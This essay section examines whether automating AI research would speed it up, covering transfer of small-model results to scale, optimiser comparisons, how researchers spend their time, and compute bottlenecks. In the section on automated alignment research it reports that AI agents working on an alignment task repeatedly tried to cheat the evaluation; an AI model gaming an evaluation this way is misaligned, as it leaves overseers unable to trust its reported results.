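Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer, but few are widely used. Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of them in a single codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained models of about 223 million parameters and tested them on tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been invented in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

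The models in this study were all about the same size, so it isn't evidence about scale, but it does show that a published gain can disappear when another team tests the method. When an idea fails on a large model, then, the model's size may not be the reason. Narang and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed, which may have been unfair to methods that need their own settings.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) trained over 100 models from ten families of architecture, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture changed with scale. One of the ten, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated search. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, its second-smallest version scored 66.2 against 65.3 for the standard transformer. It scored lower than the standard transformer at all three larger sizes,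 with 78.2 against 81.5 at the largest. The small lead could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the three lower scores in a row. Other architectures also kept up with the standard transformer at small sizes and fell behind with more compute.

A newer study, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), accounts more carefully for chance. It tested 19 more recent modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters. (The paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline.) The researchers trained the baseline three times to see how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. Six modifications looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. After a correction for the number of modifications tested, only two improvements remained.

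The team then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Nine finished training, and those that had helped or hurt at the smaller size did so again, although the ranking among the helpful ones shifted. The other three broke down during training, including HybridNorm, one of the two confirmed improvements. HybridNorm rearranges the steps that keep a network's internal values in a stable range. It failed in all three attempts, within the first 3,500 training steps. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every method, so different settings might have prevented the failure. But HybridNorm's score at 1.2 billion parameters gave no sign of the problem. A scaling curve can show that a gain is shrinking steadily, but it may not show that a method will fail outright at a larger size.

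A laboratory that extrapolates only the loss can miss most of the damage a change does to a model's abilities. Zhao and colleagues also found that replacing one step in the transformer's attention mechanism, which weighs the relevance of earlier words, raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points.

### Whether better optimisers lose their advantage

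An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's weights at each training step. Most companies have used AdamW, and researchers have often claimed that a new optimiser trains models up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They spent much of their effort on hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

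Part of the claimed advantage of alternative optimisers over AdamW came from poor comparisons. Wen and colleagues made a widely copied AdamW recipe up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. The ranking of optimisers could also change late in training, so a laboratory can't safely save compute by stopping each run early.

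Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They suspect that researchers choose worse settings for large models, because tuning them is too expensive, and then blame the optimiser. In their own experiments, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings were adjusted for model size using the right rule. With the wrong rule, the advantage quickly disappeared.

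The rule for the learning rate follows from how a layer adds up its inputs. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the same small amount at each step, and each unit in a layer sums the signals from every unit in the layer before. In a layer ten times as wide, ten times as many changed weights push the sum in the same direction, so the same learning rate changes the output about ten times as much, which can make training unstable. Dividing the learning rate by ten cancels the effect. This approach, called maximal update parameterisation (μP), gives a different formula for each optimiser. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) credits a 2021 method based on μP with letting researchers tune a small model and use the same settings, suitably rescaled, on a wider one without further tuning. Qiu and colleagues found that, even with μP, the best learning rate for some optimisers still drifted as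 models grew, and further corrections were needed.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies differ in too many details to settle the matter. Wen and colleagues tuned carefully, but at 1.2 billion parameters they mostly extrapolated their settings from smaller models, and they checked the extrapolation only for AdamW. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models. If Qiu and colleagues are right, some ideas that appeared to fail at scale were good but were tested with bad settings, and better rules for choosing settings would make small experiments generally more reliable.

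### Gains that small tests understate

Small tests can also make a method look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves gives a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and several hundred times at 2023 levels.

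The benefits of most other improvements depended less on scale. The team removed four common refinements from a modern transformer, including its newer activation function and its way of encoding word positions. The simpler version needed more compute, but the gap hardly changed as the models grew. For small refinements like these, the third premise seems to hold, at least over the sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested. However, they estimate that such refinements account for little of the progress from 2012 to 2023. They attribute 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

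One is the transformer, and the other is a correction to a scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text, and they recommended too little text. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the models, some parameters the team hadn't counted, and one training setting that should have changed with model size. Following the advice wasted little compute within the range Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would have wasted nearly three quarters of the compute at 2023 budgets.

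A weakness of these estimates is that they rely on the kind of small tests whose limits they are meant to show, extrapolating about a millionfold from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The figure for 2017 is reassuringly close to earlier estimates of 20 to 60 times, though somewhat higher. Gundlach and colleagues warn, however, that the later figures are sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's exponent.

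If they are roughly right, how fast AI research appears to progress depends on the scale at which one measures it. Drawing on this work, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Some methods, like method A in the crossing example, may also do worse than existing ones on small models but better on large ones. An AI system that tested methods only on small models would reject these, however many experiments it ran.

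The transformer was a less extreme case. It beat the LSTM at every size tested, so a small experiment would have led researchers to underestimate it but not to reject it.

### Ideas from small models that did carry over

The Muon optimizer began in a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Developers later used Muon to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Qiu and colleagues note that it has worked in models with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as in the contest. Measuring how much it helps at that size would require a second full-size training run with AdamW.

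An automated search has produced a more modest success. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026, AI agents set up by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, ran 700 experiments in two days. The agents were trying to improve the training of a small, 12-layer language model. A blog account, *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026), reports that they found about 20 changes that lowered the loss and also worked on a 24-layer model. Together, the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

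This was a fair test because it tried the chosen changes again on the larger model. Some of the 20 may still be useless, since the test measured only their combined gain. But both models are tiny by current standards, and doubling the number of layers is a much smaller jump than going from a laboratory's test models to its flagship.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced 36 innovations, all later used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did. The transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Engineers can check the output of such an innovation without training a large model,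 although they may need many chips to test its speed.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and his list contains only innovations that made it into a large model. The list therefore shows that good ideas often start small, but not what fraction of promising results in small models also hold in large ones. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas that work on small models, and 20 of them also work on its largest. All 20 would appear on a list like Barnett's as cheap discoveries, though most of the cost may have gone into identifying those 20.

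The gap in compute between an experiment and the model that uses its result may also be growing. Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations, leaving out those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If both figures are right, the gap widens by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

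### Automated alignment research on production models

Anthropic has tested whether methods found by AI agents work on the models it sells. In one experiment, nine copies of Claude worked on a well-defined problem in alignment research. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that they came close to a perfect score within five days and outperformed human researchers, though they repeatedly tried to cheat the evaluation. Two of their ideas carried over only partly to new mathematics and coding data. When Anthropic tried the most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its regular training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

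A small benefit could have gone undetected, and one method is limited evidence. But the agents had met the standard they were working to, and a near-perfect score in the experiment was still a poor guide to what would happen in production.

A second experiment, from August 2026, went better. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct bad behaviour in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full procedure.

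Anthropic measured this gain on the large model itself, so the result doesn't have to carry over from a smaller one. Many changes made late in training may be testable this way. Training an existing model on 2,000 more examples costs very little compared with building it, so a company can afford to try dozens of fixes at full size. Trying dozens of new architectures at full size would mean training dozens of large models from scratch. The third premise therefore matters less for late adjustments than for changes to the early, expensive part of training.

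### Mice and small models

Drug researchers know this problem well, because many drugs that work in mice fail in people. Most drugs that enter Phase II trials have already shown some benefit in animals, but more than half fail at that stage.

Some of the reasons that drugs work in mice but fail in people also apply to methods tested on small models. In both fields, researchers choose candidates with a cheap test, and some candidates do well by luck. The best settings can also change with size. A person weighs nearly 3,000 times as much as a mouse, but 3,000 times the dose could be dangerous, because the body's capacity to clear a drug grows more slowly than its weight. A good drug may fail at the wrong dose, just as a good optimiser may fail at the wrong learning rate. A drug that would help people but does nothing for mice rarely reaches a human trial, and a laboratory may similarly discard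 a method that helps only large models.

Mice differ from people in more than size. They have different genes and a different immune system, and they often don't get the disease being studied unless researchers induce it. Rats, dogs and monkeys are closer to people in size, but each differs from people in its own way. If a drug works well in mice and less well in monkeys, researchers can't extrapolate from those two results to predict how well it will work in patients. AI researchers, by contrast, can train the same architecture on the same kind of text at 100 million parameters, 300 million, a billion and so on. If a gain shrinks as models grow, as Wen and colleagues found with optimisers, they can see this before they pay for the largest model.

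Testing an idea on a series of increasingly large models takes little compute if each size is run once, but a careful comparison takes much more. Suppose each step up in size takes ten times the compute. One run at every size below the largest then takes, in total, about 11 per cent of the compute of the largest run. Comparing two methods, with three runs of each at every size, takes six times that, or about two thirds of the largest run's compute, to test one idea. Skipping the largest of these smaller sizes reduces the total to about 7 per cent, but the laboratory then has to extrapolate across a factor of 100 in compute instead of 10. Estimates of how well extra thinking can replace compute also depend on how close to the frontier experiments have to be.

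The ladder is also less useful for abilities that small models lack. Suppose a company wants to know which of two training methods makes a model better at software projects that take a week. A small model may fail every project under both methods, so the company can't tell which is better. If the method applies late in training, the company can test it directly on a large model it already has. But if the method has to be in place from the start and the ability appears only in large models, the company has to train a new large model to test it.

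## How machine learning researchers spend their time

Even if small experiments were perfectly reliable, someone would still have to think of them, write the code and interpret the results. The fourth premise of the case for fast automation is that this cognitive labour limits progress more than compute, people or physical data do. Coding agents help most with writing the code, so it matters how much of a researcher's week goes into that, but nobody seems to have published a reliable figure.

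### What researchers report

The most detailed descriptions date from before coding agents became common. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Six stressed the importance of choosing a good idea, but their descriptions suggest that they spend little dedicated time on it. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. One estimated that debugging takes about 70 per cent of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails.

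The work also varied a lot from role to role. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while one participant painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. Senior researchers spent less time on engineering and more on managing others.

Owen didn't measure anyone's hours, and the participants' own guesses varied widely. One said that an agent that could carry out a well-defined experiment alone would automate 60 per cent of their time, while another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both could be right about their own jobs. By Amdahl's law, the first researcher could work at most 2.5 times as fast. If the second meant three days out of 60, their limit is about 1.05 times.

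Later sources don't fill the gap. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, and asked how they divided their working time, but it didn't analyse the answers in its report. Surveys by AI companies have been small and mostly about productivity. METR notes that those published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a poll for the later Claude Mythos had 130.

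Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over 60 tasks at frontier companies, in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It rates how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, but doesn't estimate how long people spend on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these categories to sort the tokens (pieces of text) that its coding agents produce for researchers. Between January and August 2026, the number of tokens grew in every category, and high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Token counts are a poor guide to people's hours, because a researcher may spend a week on a decision that takes one sentence to write down.

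### An illustrative week

Without measurements of how researchers divide their time, any calculation has to start from a guess. The invented week below shows what would happen if AI made coding and debugging ten times faster and changed nothing else.

| Activity | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and planning | 4 | 4 |
| Coding and debugging | 16 | 1.6 |
| Waiting for runs | 10 | 10 |
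| Analysing results | 6 | 6 |
| Meetings, reading and writing | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 25.6 |

If coding takes 16 of a researcher's 40 hours and becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 25.6 hours, so the researcher is about 1.56 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other tasks would still take 24 hours, which limits the speedup to about 1.67 times. The tenfold improvement therefore achieves most of the possible gain. Making coding faster still would hardly help, because it now takes only about 6 per cent of the researcher's time.

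The economist Benjamin Jones has turned this into a general model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, of which machines can do a share γ. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between machines and people so as to make the fastest progress. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine does it more cheaply. Suppose machines start out costing exactly as much as people for the tasks they can do, and then become *C* times more cost-effective. Progress speeds up by

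[γ × *C*^(σ−1) + (1 − γ)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. (Jones writes the formula with θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ).) The model assumes that σ is below 1, so the tasks are complements and the scarce ones limit how much the rest can contribute. At σ = 0 the tasks can't replace one another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with γ in place of *p* and *C* in place of *s*.

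As machines improve at their tasks, the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on people. Jones shows that a 1 per cent improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1 per cent times their share of the budget. In the illustrative week, with hours as the budget and σ = 0, the first 1 per cent improvement in coding speeds up the research as a whole by about 0.4 per cent, but after the tenfold improvement, another 1 per cent adds only about 0.06 per cent. It then helps much more to give the machines a new task, such as analysing results, than to make them better at coding. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

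### Whether the shares stay fixed

Making code easier to produce may also change the mix of work that a project needs. A researcher might test twenty settings instead of thinking hard about which one to test. The formula gives quite different results for the illustrative week if code can replace thought in this way.

| σ | Speed-up with coding ten times faster | Limit as coding time falls to zero | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Amount of code written |
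|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 times | 1.67 times | 6% | 1.6 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.89 times | 2.78 times | 17% | 4.4 times as much |
| 1 | 2.51 times | No limit | 40% | 10 times as much |

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, uses the same formula to interpret a figure from Anthropic. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If the mix of work were fixed, they could at most have doubled their output of code, however fast the coding became. The eightfold increase implies that coding became 23 times faster and now takes 17 per cent of their time if σ = 0.5, or that it became eight times faster and still takes half their time if σ = 1. Anthropic could find out which value of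 σ is closer to the truth by measuring how its staff divide their time.

Longer code for the same task explains only part of the increase. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing eight by the higher figure still leaves a threefold increase, more than the fixed mix allows. Much of the extra code may also be barely useful, which is harder to rule out. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. His calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. If they write more code partly because it has become fun, the eightfold increase is weaker evidence about σ.

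### Other projects and skipped analyses

Researchers can work on other projects while a program runs. METR (2026) reported in February that developers in one of its studies often worked on an unrelated task while an agent finished. Suppose the researcher in the illustrative week fills all ten waiting hours with other projects. One project then needs 30 hours of attention before AI and 15.6 afterwards, so the researcher can complete 1.92 times as many projects, with a limit of 2.14. But each project still takes 25.6 hours from start to finish. Running projects in parallel helps a company much more if it has many independent ideas to test than if each experiment depends on the result of the last. The company also needs enough chips for the extra runs. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 to a record in August, but its available compute also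 grew significantly.

Because AI makes code faster to write, people also do analyses they would otherwise have skipped. In the METR survey, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times faster with AI, but the medians on questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a gap of this kind. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of 20 is 20 times faster at that task, but hasn't saved 19 hours if they would never have built it by hand. Comparing speeds can also understate the benefit of AI, because it leaves out valuable work that would have been impossible without it.

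These figures are self-reports from a convenience sample, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part. In the early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

People also choose different projects when they have AI. Some developers in METR's study were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This makes it difficult to compare a researcher's week with AI to a week before AI, since the two might include different projects.

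### A check from ordinary software

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that AI research is largely software engineering. If so, AI should at least bring large gains in ordinary software, where engineers can usually test their work quickly and don't have to wait for a model to train.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a study of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. AI judges estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of the contributors' working days had changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work in total, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day without AI, so AI must have helped if the estimates are roughly right.

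The earlier figure rests on only 101 working days, so 2 per cent means about two days. The later quarters are more informative. According to Epoch AI, the share was about 1 per cent in the second half of 2025, then 5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the second. Even in that last quarter, about 75 per cent of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, a gain of less than 1.5 times over an eight-hour day. Contributors may have spent part of those days on planning, reviews or other code, so their gain on the coding itself could be larger. But the study measures code by effort, and a change that would have taken 20 hours by hand may make little difference to users.

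Evidence from Codex suggests that on some days, though still a minority, AI multiplies an engineer's output several times over. The average gain is probably no larger in AI research, where people spend less of their time coding and more of it waiting.

### Faster feedback for human researchers

Paleka (2025) argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that a company can speed up its research a great deal without automating whole projects. Paleka thinks AI systems' ability to do research alone is a poor guide to how quickly a company is accelerating. A more important factor, in Paleka's view, is how much AI shortens the researcher's feedback loop, the time between having an idea and learning whether it works. AI can help by turning instructions into code, checking the code for suspicious logic, running experiments, spotting odd data, and alerting researchers when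 a run goes wrong.

The argument depends on how AI companies train their systems. Training a model to have good ideas is hard because the company has few examples and learns only much later which ideas were good. Checking code or monitoring a run provides many examples with clear outcomes. People also do these tasks at a keyboard, so a company can record its own researchers and train a model to imitate them. On this view, companies can get large gains with existing methods, even if their systems remain bad at doing research on their own.

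Some of these tasks also cut time that was assumed to be fixed in the illustrative week. If half of the waiting is for runs that a bug has ruined, an agent that catches every such bug before the run starts saves five hours. Together with the faster coding, this shortens the week from 40 hours to 20.6, a speed-up of 1.94 times, although no individual run is faster. Agents already seem to help with such troubleshooting at OpenAI, which reports that attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and that one of these teams has stopped holding them.

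*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) supports Paleka's distinction between autonomy and acceleration. In Burtsev's mathematical model, progress depends on how much of the potential gain from better AI survives evaluation and reaches the next system. People can remain closely involved if they evaluate and integrate results efficiently, while a fully autonomous system contributes little if its results fail evaluation. Burtsev also warns that human review can become a bottleneck as the number of results grows.

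That is the main difficulty for Paleka's argument. A researcher who stays involved also limits how fast the work can go. At OpenAI, over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. To intervene, the researcher has to notice the problem and remember what the experiment was for, perhaps while supervising several other agents.

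Handing over the coding may also make a researcher worse at the remaining work. Two of the people Owen interviewed said researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results. One of them argued that, in novel work, writing the code yourself shows you which decisions you are making and helps you trace errors later. If that is right, some of the 16 coding hours in the illustrative week are also spent thinking, and a researcher who gives them up may need longer to analyse the results. This matters less for routine code, such as a script that restarts a crashed run.

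Paleka's argument is strongest for this routine work, and for companies whose researchers spend much of their time on it. The argument doesn't require *p* to be close to 1, and making each researcher two or three times as productive would still be a large gain. But that gain is in the researchers' labour, and the speed of the research also depends on how long their runs take and how many the company can afford.

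## Computing power for experiments as a bottleneck

Even if AI systems did all the thinking and coding at an AI company, the company would still need chips to run its experiments. The fourth premise of the case for fast automation fails if the supply of chips limits AI research the way laboratory time limits biology. Most researchers expect the supply of chips to slow an automated company somewhat, but they disagree about whether it would cap progress near today's pace or far above it.

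### What companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About 10 per cent of this paid for final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 per cent paid for experiments in a broad sense, including trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that a company trains but never releases (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

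Journalists took the 2024 figures from documents OpenAI had shown investors before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to fill some gaps. For example, OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two, so it doubled the reported $1 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would still account for only about 12 per cent of the total.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The experiments' share of the actual calculations is probably lower than their share of spending, because researchers stop to fix bugs or wait between runs, leaving chips idle more often than during final runs.

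These figures show that companies value experiments, but they don't show that progress would stall without more of them. A company might buy many experiments because compute is a cheap substitute for careful thought. If so, abundant careful thought could replace many of those experiments.

### Thirty copies of every colleague

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each person at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times faster. The company would have 900 times as much cognitive labour, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate. The copies would run on extra chips.

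Most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for compute, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. The five gave widely varying estimates of the overall pace of progress.

| Researcher | Estimate for the automated company | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 times, rising to 3 |
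| 2 | 5 years of progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years of progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years of progress in under 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years of progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 times, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Even the highest estimate is far below 900. Much of the disagreement is about how much more a company could learn from the same compute. Researcher 3 thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times faster, while Researcher 1 expected a gain of 5 per cent. Researcher 3 also thought that dividing chips and people better between projects could make a whole project 10 to 100 times faster, but Researcher 4 said it "doesn't matter very much".

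The interviewees expected small experiments to gain the most from AI labour. Writing the code is usually the slowest part of a small experiment, whereas researchers have removed most bugs by the time they start a large one. But one interviewee said small experiments might miss some methods. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

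Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were common. The scenario is also generous, because a real company would have to divide its chips between running the copies and running their experiments.

### A formula for labour and compute

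Economists use production functions to calculate how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Both sides of the debate about compute have relied on this one:

*Y* = (*a*·*L*^ρ + (1 − *a*)·*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *L* is cognitive labour (human or AI), and *K* is experimental compute. Each starts at 1, its level today. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much labour matters compared with compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which here is between labour and compute rather than between research tasks. The two inputs are complements if ρ is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes if it is positive (σ above 1). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *Y* = *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*).

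Suppose *a* is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 10. If ρ is −0.4, 10^(−0.4) is about 0.40. The average of 0.40 and 1 is 0.70, and 0.70^(−2.5) is about 2.4, so progress becomes about 2.4 times as fast. The table gives the results for other values.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
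| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The results differ fairly little with ten times the labour but greatly with a thousand times. A company's experience of hiring more people is therefore weak evidence of what a huge AI workforce would achieve.

The ceilings in the first two rows arise because a negative ρ makes *L*^ρ shrink towards zero as labour grows. What remains is (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ) × *K*, which depends only on compute. Doubling the compute doubles the ceiling, but extra labour can't raise it.

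The ceiling also depends heavily on *a*, which equals labour's current share of research spending if a company divides its budget efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is one third, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2.

The interviewees' answers imply a wide range of values for ρ. If *a* is 0.5, a speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, and a speed-up of 20 implies about −0.07. In that case, all five interviewees' answers imply that labour and compute are complements. If *a* is one third, however, a speed-up of 20 implies a ρ slightly above zero, which means the speed-up has no ceiling.

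### An estimate borrowed from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that if AI systems automated research on AI software but had a fixed stock of chips, progress would probably not run away, because AI research needs data from experiments as well as thought. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing as an example. It concluded that, with a σ this low, the acceleration would end before software became ten times more efficient.

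Epoch AI offered two further pieces of evidence. AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress of the software fields it had studied, both about three- to fourfold a year. Researchers in many fields had also automated much of their programming without any dramatic acceleration in science. Neither point is strong. Investors' enthusiasm could have driven both the growth in compute and the progress in software, and the automation of programming concerns how tasks combine with one another, not how thought combines with experiments. Epoch AI called the evidence low-quality and accepted that σ might be 1 or higher in AI research.

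Tom Davidson, who wrote the feedback argument with Eth, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He challenges nearly every step of Epoch AI's argument.

Estimates from factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold. A runaway would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. But the formula can count better workers as a larger *L*, so the same ceiling applies to them. Skill raises the ceiling only if it lets researchers learn more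 from the same compute.

The value of σ may not be fixed. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, close to 1. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first but later invent methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. That seems optimistic if the new methods rely on smaller experiments, because the company would need some large runs to learn which small results to trust.

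Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability, so a fixed supply of chips doesn't fix the number of experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

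This is a good argument against the idea that near-frontier experiments alone set the pace. But the total compute available for experiments grew enormously over the same ten years, so we can't tell from that period what would happen if it stopped growing. Growth has continued since. Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

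If ρ is −0.4 and *a* is 0.5, even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software progress more than 5.7 times faster. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts even one below 30, because a company with unlimited thought could design every experiment better, end failing ones early and optimise all its software. Davidson therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

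Forethought's interviews, published a month earlier, don't support this intuition very well. Researchers 1 and 2 expected only about a threefold speed-up, as did Researcher 4 for ten years' worth of progress. With *a* at 0.5 in the formula, a threefold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a ceiling only slightly above three. The interviewees were imagining copies of their colleagues, though, and might have given higher figures for a superintelligence.

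Some improvements need little compute. One interviewee gave the example of scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks its tasks into steps. Davidson argues that a company would shift its effort to whichever route compute limits least, so the bottleneck objection works only if compute limits every route. But the routes that need little compute may run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI quickly improves one part of the software, then progress stalls because the other parts haven't improved. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. Chip code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

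Davidson's position is closer to Epoch AI's than this list of objections suggests. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, and isn't sure whether this is a real disagreement with Epoch AI's conclusion.

### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

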